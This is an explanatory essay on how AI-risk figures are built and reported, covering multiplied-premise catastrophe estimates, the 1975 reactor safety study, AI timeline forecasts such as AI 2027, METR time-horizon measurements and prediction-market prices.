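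Even the less extreme reviewers can agree on the total by coincidence. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave the first premise 10% and trillion-dollar damage 95% if the earlier premises held, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If they had reported only their totals, they would have seemed to agree, but a breakthrough that made APS systems possible next year would alarm Wallace and barely change the engineer's view.

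Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected APS systems by about 2030, gave probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The difference was not a mistake, since reviewers could give an overall estimate that differed from the product, and he shared the worry that arguments with many steps produce totals that are too low.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be built, but much less likely that humanity would fail to cope with them. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three they multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith read their written reasons and didn't change his estimates much. He also pointed out that their 40% on the last premise is largely an ethical judgment, for which a good forecasting record is little help.

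The forecasters' six median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. A report that multiplies median factors to describe a "typical forecaster" can therefore be wrong by a factor of five about what typical forecasters believe.

### When each factor is a distribution

So far each premise has had one number. Suppose instead that an analyst isn't sure whether a factor is 0.1 or 0.9 and considers the two equally likely. With two such factors, independent of each other, there are four equally likely products:

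0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Their mean is 1.00 / 4 = 0.25, which is also the product of the two means, 0.5 × 0.5, but their median is 0.09. High and low factors don't cancel out, because a low factor shrinks the product and a high one can't raise it.

The gap widens with every factor. With six factors, the mean is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The median case has three low factors and three high ones, which gives 0.07%. More than half of the mean comes from just one of the 64 combinations, the one where all six factors are high and the product is 53%.

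For independent factors X and Y, the mean of the product always equals the product of the means. Otherwise there is an extra term:

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is positive when the factors tend to be high together. If the two factors above are always both high or both low, their product is either 0.81 or 0.01, and its mean is 0.41 instead of 0.25. The extra 0.16 is the covariance. With six factors that always move together, the mean rises from 1.6% to 27%. An analyst who assumes independence without good reason can understate the mean risk by a factor of 17, even if the mean of every factor is correct.

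### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, the health economist Bates applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's model. Bates concluded that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. Bates posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow and entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity whose own central estimate was 15%.

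The inputs came from a survey of 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each step of a modified version of the model. This version assumed that someone would build human-level AI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to kill. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%.

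The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on. It multiplies the answers, records the product and starts again. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

Bates compared the 1.6% with the 18.7% obtained by averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages. Bates attributed the difference to uncertainty that other analysts had ignored.

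| What is multiplied | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average answer to each question | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Answers from different people, drawn at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The first two means are practically identical, as they must be when the draws are independent, so accounting for the uncertainty didn't lower the mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only with the geometric mean of odds, which is very sensitive to tiny values, and random draws produce many of them.

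A commenter who worked at the foundation behind the contest used two coins to show which average should guide action. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. A player wins only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average, and a player should take it. The geometric mean of odds is just under 10%, at which the bet looks like a loss of about $10. Someone offered many such pairs of coins would miss out on a good deal of money by trusting the lower figure. The mean is the right figure for a single decision with fixed stakes, and in Bates' case it is six times the headline number.

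Assuming independence also affects the estimate, because drawing each answer from a different person breaks up any consistent optimism or pessimism. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%, though some of the rise may come from unanswered questions. Whether to keep the answers together depends on why they are correlated. If some people are pessimistic about everything, mixing the answers removes a bias. If they have noticed something that makes several steps more likely at once, such as very fast progress in AI, mixing discards information. The second explanation must account for at least part of the correlation, because fast progress would plausibly make systems harder to test, more tempting to use and harder to stop.

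The low figure also depends on a few respondents. In reply to a reader's question, Bates reran the model without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates was right that the distribution holds information that no average does. If half of the products are below 3% and the mean of all of them is 9.7%, the other half must average somewhere between 17% and 20%. It would be useful to find out, if possible, which half is closer to the truth before spending billions on precautions, and Bates identified whether humans could contain an AI that was trying to take control as the question most worth studying. But the "worlds" in the essay are combinations of different people's survey answers. Half of them come out low because many combinations include at least one low answer, and this isn't evidence that the real world has a 50%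 chance of being safe.

### The reactor study of 1975

Nuclear engineers faced the same two problems half a century ago: dependence between factors, and uncertainty that is left out of the headline figure. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, which estimated the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. Hardly any such accidents had been recorded, so the analysts calculated the estimate from the probabilities of smaller events. An event tree starts from a mishap such as a burst pipe and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree traces each system's failure back to broken components or human errors. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident.

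The method was new, and some people involved were nervous about it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the safety expert Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

After complaints from Congress, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the error bounds on the accident probabilities "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

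Common-cause failures in engineering are similar to correlated premises. If each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire that burns through both sets of cables, both fail about one time in 1,000.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In its letters and policy statement (1979), it said the summary had misled people by not conveying the full consequences of an accident and by not putting enough emphasis on how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis and colleagues had noted that the summary gave little prominence to harms other than early deaths, such as delayed cancers and contaminated land. Readers could therefore place too much confidence in the estimates and view reactors more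 favourably, compared with other dangers, than the study justified.

The comparisons had spread most widely. The regulator's 1975 press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It gave no range for either figure. Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary. It was also by far the most widely read part of the study.

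The correction was easy to misread as well. A few days later, the presenter of *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that some of the government's reassurance had been unfounded. That was true, but it didn't mean that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the contractor Science Applications judged that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. If so, the study overstated both the danger and its own precision.

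The regulator stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable but kept the method. Its staff could still use it to compare designs or rank accident sequences, because errors shared by both sides of a comparison tend to cancel. Anyone who compared nuclear risk with other risks had to show the wide range of uncertainty, and copies of the study could go out only with the critical review attached. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. The parts of the model were more useful than the total, since the study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was neglecting both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says this kind of analysis now plays a major role in how it regulates.

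### Simulating the misuse of AI

Risk models of AI misuse have begun to borrow from this tradition. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI released nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study and from AI models prompted to act as experts. Both groups had to judge how an AI system's score on tests of hacking skill would translate into these quantities. A Monte Carlo simulation then carried the uncertainty through to the results by drawing a value for each factor from its range, multiplying the values and repeating the process many times.

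The simulation is worth running because multiplying only the best guesses can understate the expected loss by more than half. Suppose the best guesses are 100 criminal groups, ten attacks each per year, a 5% chance of success and a loss of $1 million per success. Multiplying them gives $50 million a year. If each of the four figures is equally likely to be half or double the best guess, independently of the others, the median loss is still $50 million. But the mean, or expected loss, is $122 million, and the middle half of the results runs from $12.5 million to $200 million.

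SaferAI's main published finding is about uplift, the difference between attackers with AI and attackers without it. In its risk models, AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though how it did so varied between models. Reporting a difference is sensible for the reason the nuclear regulator gave, since an error in the estimated number of criminal groups affects both sides of the comparison.

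The weakest step is probably the one from test scores to real attacks, for which there is little data. AI systems also already score so high on Cybench, one of the tests used, that it can't measure much further progress. Estimates from AI models need care too, because models trained on much the same text may agree with one another without adding independent evidence. A simulation that draws each factor separately leaves out the possibility that a more capable AI raises all of them together. As with Carlsmith's premises, that would make the mean loss higher than the model's estimate.

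## Forecast dates and measured capabilities

Some of the most quoted figures in the debate about AI risk are dates by which forecasters expect AI to reach some level of ability, or measurements of what it can do now, rather than probabilities of harm. Arguments about risk need both. Carlsmith's first premise was that dangerous systems would be possible by 2070, and someone who expects them in 2028 sees far less time to make them safe than someone who expects them in 2060. Measurements matter largely because AI that could automate AI research might then improve very quickly. About half of the AI Digest survey dealt with benchmarks related to AI research, which Epoch AI connects to this worry.

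A headline can give a forecast date as a single year and a measured capability as a single number of hours. Each figure is one point on a curve, and choosing a different point can change the figure a lot.

### The year in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) within 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though many readers took the year in the title for the authors' best estimate. *AI 2027* kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

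The mode and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster spreads belief about such an event like this:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 26% | 21% |

The forecast's mode is 2027. Its median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The 10th percentile is 2027 and the 90th is after 2040, if it exists. The forecaster can correctly call 2027 the most likely year and still give an 84% chance that the event won't happen then.

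The real distributions were much wider. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 (168 years), and that of his co-author Eli Lifland ran from 2028 to 2165 (137 years). Each range describes one person's uncertainty. The people who worked on the forecast also disagreed with one another. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines part, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

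Press reports treated the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, and described a "delay" when the AI Futures Project published later dates. In January 2026 the group replied that its authors had never been confident that it would arrive that year. Their median forecasts had moved later, but from 2028.

A forecaster's median can also move later without any change of mind. If the forecaster in the table reaches the end of 2027 and the event hasn't happened, 79% of the original probability is left. Half of that is 39.5%, and the running total from 2028 onwards first passes 39.5% in 2033. The median has moved three years later, although the relative odds of the remaining years are the same as before. A newspaper that reported only the two medians would make it look as if the forecaster had backed away from the earlier forecast.

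### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that this assumption largely determines the answer in advance.

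Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it starts. It reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 34 months from a horizon of one hour and in 42 months from a horizon of one minute. With steady five-month doublings, it would take 55 and 84 months. Under the accelerating curve, a 60-fold error in today's horizon changes the date by only about seven months.

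Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the acceleration. He argued that an AI that can do any task a person can do has, in effect, an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a fair reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Past data are little help. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in finite time. A later reanalysis reached the conclusion stated in its title, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

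Even in 2025, Lifland did not fully trust the model. Its forecast for superhuman coders was December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By August 2026, the forecasters had conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

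### From late 2029 to "2027 after all"

The forecasts have since moved both earlier and later, and the milestone has changed too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep for software engineering than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research staff.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
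| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 (three months earlier: late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

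The biggest reason for the November change was an outside estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's central guess that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues converted the central guess into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

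One way to get 1.7 is to raise the doubling, a factor of 2, to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, the news would have been much less surprising, and a reader who sees only 1.7 can't tell how much of the new forecast depends on it.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched 1.7, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods share inputs and the filtered model's predictions had just proved badly wrong. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

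Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The post's full title says that the intelligence explosion looks set for "2027 After All", the sort of headline the authors had complained about in January. The text is more careful and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone quoting the date should repeat that condition, since the same authors are urging a pause.

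Their comparisons with the original scenario need the same care. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues described the AI-driven speed-up as five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are consistent because the pace figure combines many metrics, while the November figure covers only the speed-up.

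### How METR gets a time horizon

METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, and the AI is usually several times faster than people.

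METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a post on modelling choices by METR (2026) explain the calculation.

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are none, a researcher usually estimates the length.
2. The AI model tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
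3. A computer fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 80% instead gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h was 12 hours and β works out to about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task, and a 2% chance of failure on a one-minute task.

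The interval comes from bootstrapping, the resampling method used in the Delphi study. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so the computer draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
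| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so a journalist could truthfully report either a doubling or hardly any change, depending on the measure used.

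### Why the interval widens

To estimate the task length at which success drops to one half, METR needs many tasks around that length. It had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The top of the interval for this estimate is about four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and more than eleven times the bottom for Opus 4.6. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, 60.6 hours, is twice the length of the longest task. The curve at that length is extrapolated, and a resample that leaves out a few failures on long tasks can shift it a lot. The interval for the length at which success drops to 80% widened much less, because the suite has more tasks of around an hour.

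In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The notice was sensible, but people can easily copy a data point from a chart without including it.

The width of the interval also affects forecasts of the measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Opus 4.6 made this forecast look much too cautious within weeks. The interval she quotes for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains her whole forecast range. A measurement this imprecise can barely test her forecast, although she was probably right that the early jump was a sign of faster progress.

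### What the interval omits

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and says the interval covers it. The interval comes from resampling, so it covers only sampling error, which here means how much the result might vary with a different draw of similar tasks. It can't show how the result would change with other kinds of tasks, such as negotiating with a customer or choosing a research direction.

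The published intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it extends further towards long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results still fall within the published intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

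Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. The drop comes almost entirely from removing a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with, partly because analysts disagree about whether they make the horizons too long or too short. METR suspects that its time estimates for the longest tasks are too high, since the highest values in noisy data usually are, and one correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%. But METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference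 between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Two tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each task. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that ignoring this variation puts the 80% horizons off by an order of magnitude.

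Doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out of the trend. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Published estimates still differ, however. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, while more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 at the seven-month rate and eight at the four-month rate.

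"Twice as good" is also wrong because it is the length of the tasks that doubles. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

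### Test tasks and real work

The AI Futures Project once called METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The most important question about the extrapolation is how far it applies to ordinary work, and confidence intervals don't measure that. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

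*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating METR's measure gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

The comparison is rougher than those ratios suggest, because the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from an index of other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and a company's real work may include tasks that nobody could complete as specified. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for these problems alone to explain. It fits METR's expectation that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. AI may be able to do day-long tasks in well-specified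 programming but not in the research that the programming is for.

METR has since tried to narrow this gap. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

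### What LEAP's panel expected

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

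So the measure had passed the public's median and come within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months to go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the medians for this question without quartiles, so readers can't tell how many experts had already expected much more. The 18-minute gap isn't meaningful in itself either, because the 80% intervals in the table above span factors of four to six, and 3.4 hours is only 10% more than 3.1.

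The answer also depends on METR's schedule. METR asks readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and no new measurement appeared there between May 8 and early October, a period of rapid progress. The same model could also get a different horizon on the November suite because the tasks changed, so a settlement rule for such a question should name the version of the suite.

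The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do include quartiles. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year this happens was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

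The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives, roughly, 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore between those years, probably in the late 2050s.

The experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, by the same calculation. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is a higher bar for ability. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and uses evidence from after LEAP's survey, while LEAP's question also requires a vote and a limit on cost. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

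## What a market price shows, and how to report its liquidity

Traders on a prediction market make offers to buy and sell, and the exchange calculates a percentage from those offers. The traders themselves don't state probabilities, so whether the percentage represents anyone's belief depends partly on how the exchange calculates it and partly on how much money traders have committed to their offers.

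The usual contract, Yes, pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A matching contract, No, pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, so one of each always pays $1 in total. Ignoring interest and risk, someone who gives the event a 10% chance should value Yes at 10 cents and No at 90 cents.

An order book lists the offers that nobody has accepted yet. The bid is the highest price at which someone offers to buy, the ask is the lowest at which someone offers to sell, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which traders are bidding 71 cents for 75,000 Yes contracts and asking 74 cents for 5,010, so the midpoint is 72.5 cents. The last trade may have been at either of those prices or at an older one that nobody offers any more. A reporter could call the bid, the ask, the midpoint, or the last trade price "the probability".

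### Which figure appears on the screen

| Exchange | How people trade | Figure displayed as the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | Order book, real money | Midpoint, or the last trade if the bid-ask spread is wider than 10 cents |
| Kalshi | Order book, real money | "The price", not defined further; the forecast graph uses trades |
| Manifold | Automated market maker and standing orders, play money | The current market probability |

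Polymarket gives the example of a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, which it displays as 37%. Nobody can trade at 37 cents at that moment, because a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34.

Because of the rule for wide spreads, the displayed probability can fall when someone offers to pay more for Yes. Suppose the bid is 2 cents, the ask is 14 cents, and the last trade, three weeks ago, was at 12 cents. The spread is 12 cents, so the screen shows the last trade price, as 12%. If someone then bids 4 cents and nothing else changes, the spread narrows to 10 cents, the display switches to the midpoint, and the probability drops to 9%.

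Ten cents is also a wide limit for unlikely events. If the bid were 1 cent and the ask 9 cents, Polymarket would display 5%, and many of the survey medians for AI catastrophe would fall within that spread.

Kalshi is vaguer about which price it uses. Its *How are prices determined?* equates price and probability, so that a 70% chance means a 70-cent Yes contract, but doesn't specify whether the price is a midpoint or a last trade. Kalshi's *Forecast Graph* describes a forecast as "based on trades made", which suggests a last trade. Kalshi's *Price Graph* warns that the graphs "don't offer absolute probabilities", a caution that is easily left out when they are shown on television.

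Reporters can work out both the bid and the ask from Kalshi's data feed. Kalshi lists only bids there, but an offer to buy No at 26 cents is the same as an offer to sell Yes at 74 cents, so the ask for Yes is $1 minus the highest bid for No.

On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that a new trader trades against either other people's standing orders or an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each trade. A market there can display a precise probability even if no person is currently willing to trade.

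### A market about AI risk

Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median answer in AI Impacts' next survey of researchers will rise above 5%. Its price of 69% in 2026 was the chance traders gave to that change in the survey result. Someone who saw only the price and the first half of the title might think traders expected a catastrophe.

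The site shows three unlabeled figures beside the question: 49, Ṁ1k and Ṁ3.3k (Ṁ stands for mana). They are probably the number of traders, the liquidity available and the total amount traded. That reading would roughly fit Manifold's practice of adding 20 mana to a market's liquidity for each of its first 100 traders. The site shows no bid-ask spread.

The settlement rule matters more than any of these figures. The median was exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and another 5% would settle the question as No, so the outcome depends heavily on whether researchers keep choosing the same round number. It also depends on which survey counts as the next one. Automated accounts bet on No at prices from 80% down to 56% and commented that the 2023 survey might count. The question's creator then ruled that the 2024 survey would decide it, and extended the deadline until the results come out. One commenter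 also asked whether the creator would use the general question about long-run outcomes, which the description quotes, or the one about losing control of AI, whose median has been 10%. Using the second would almost certainly settle the market as Yes.

Individual bets in this market were as small as 24 mana, and its 69% price is almost no evidence of the probability of extinction. A report of that price should therefore say that the market uses play money, give the actual question, and explain that the result depends on a survey not yet published.

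### Why a price need not equal the average belief

The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that when a real-money market settles at 10 cents, its traders' average estimate of the probability isn't necessarily 10%. In his model, all traders have the same budget, care only about expected profit, and stake everything on whichever side they think is underpriced.

1. Let p be the price of Yes, and s the share of traders whose credence is above p. These traders buy Yes, and each dollar gets them 1/p contracts.
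2. The others buy No at a price of 1 − p, and each dollar gets them 1/(1 − p) contracts.
3. Every Yes needs a No on the other side, so s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which simplifies to s = p.

At a price of 10%, a tenth of the traders think the event is more likely than the price implies. The model doesn't otherwise constrain their beliefs. The mean estimate across all traders is lowest if that tenth put the probability barely above 10% and everyone else puts it at zero, which gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0%, or 1%. It is highest if that tenth are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability barely below 10%, which gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%. At a price of p, the mean can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

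For instance, if 90 traders put the probability at 0.1% and ten put it at 11%, the price would be 10%, though their average estimate is 1.2%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that Manski's range depends on how traders bet. People who dislike risk don't stake everything on a small difference of opinion. They bet more when the price is further from what they believe. If they have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which every doubling of wealth is equally welcome, a trader with wealth w and credence q buys

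w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative number of Yes contracts means buying No. All traders' purchases must add up to zero, which happens only when the price p equals the mean credence weighted by wealth. In the example above, with equal wealth, the price would be 1.2% instead of 10%. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also reports that, in theory, prices come close to the mean belief when traders are well informed, constrained and risk-averse.

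The reply seems right about people who trade with a modest part of their savings. But weighting by wealth matters a great deal when opinion is divided. If one trader with $9 million believes the probability is 30%, and 900 traders with $1,000 each believe it is 1%, the same formula gives a price of 27%. A survey of those 901 people would report a mean of 1.03% and a median of 1%. Both models also leave out everyone who doesn't trade, and people with only a vague view have good reason not to trade.

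### Ten years is a long time to wait

Buying a contract ties up money until the question settles. If savings earn 5% a year, $1 in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61 cents, today. For someone with a 10% credence, that has two consequences:

- Yes is worth 0.10 × 61 cents, or about 6 cents. Buying it and waiting is worthwhile only below that price.
- No is worth 0.90 × 61 cents, or about 55 cents. Buying it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that, which means a Yes price above about 45 cents.

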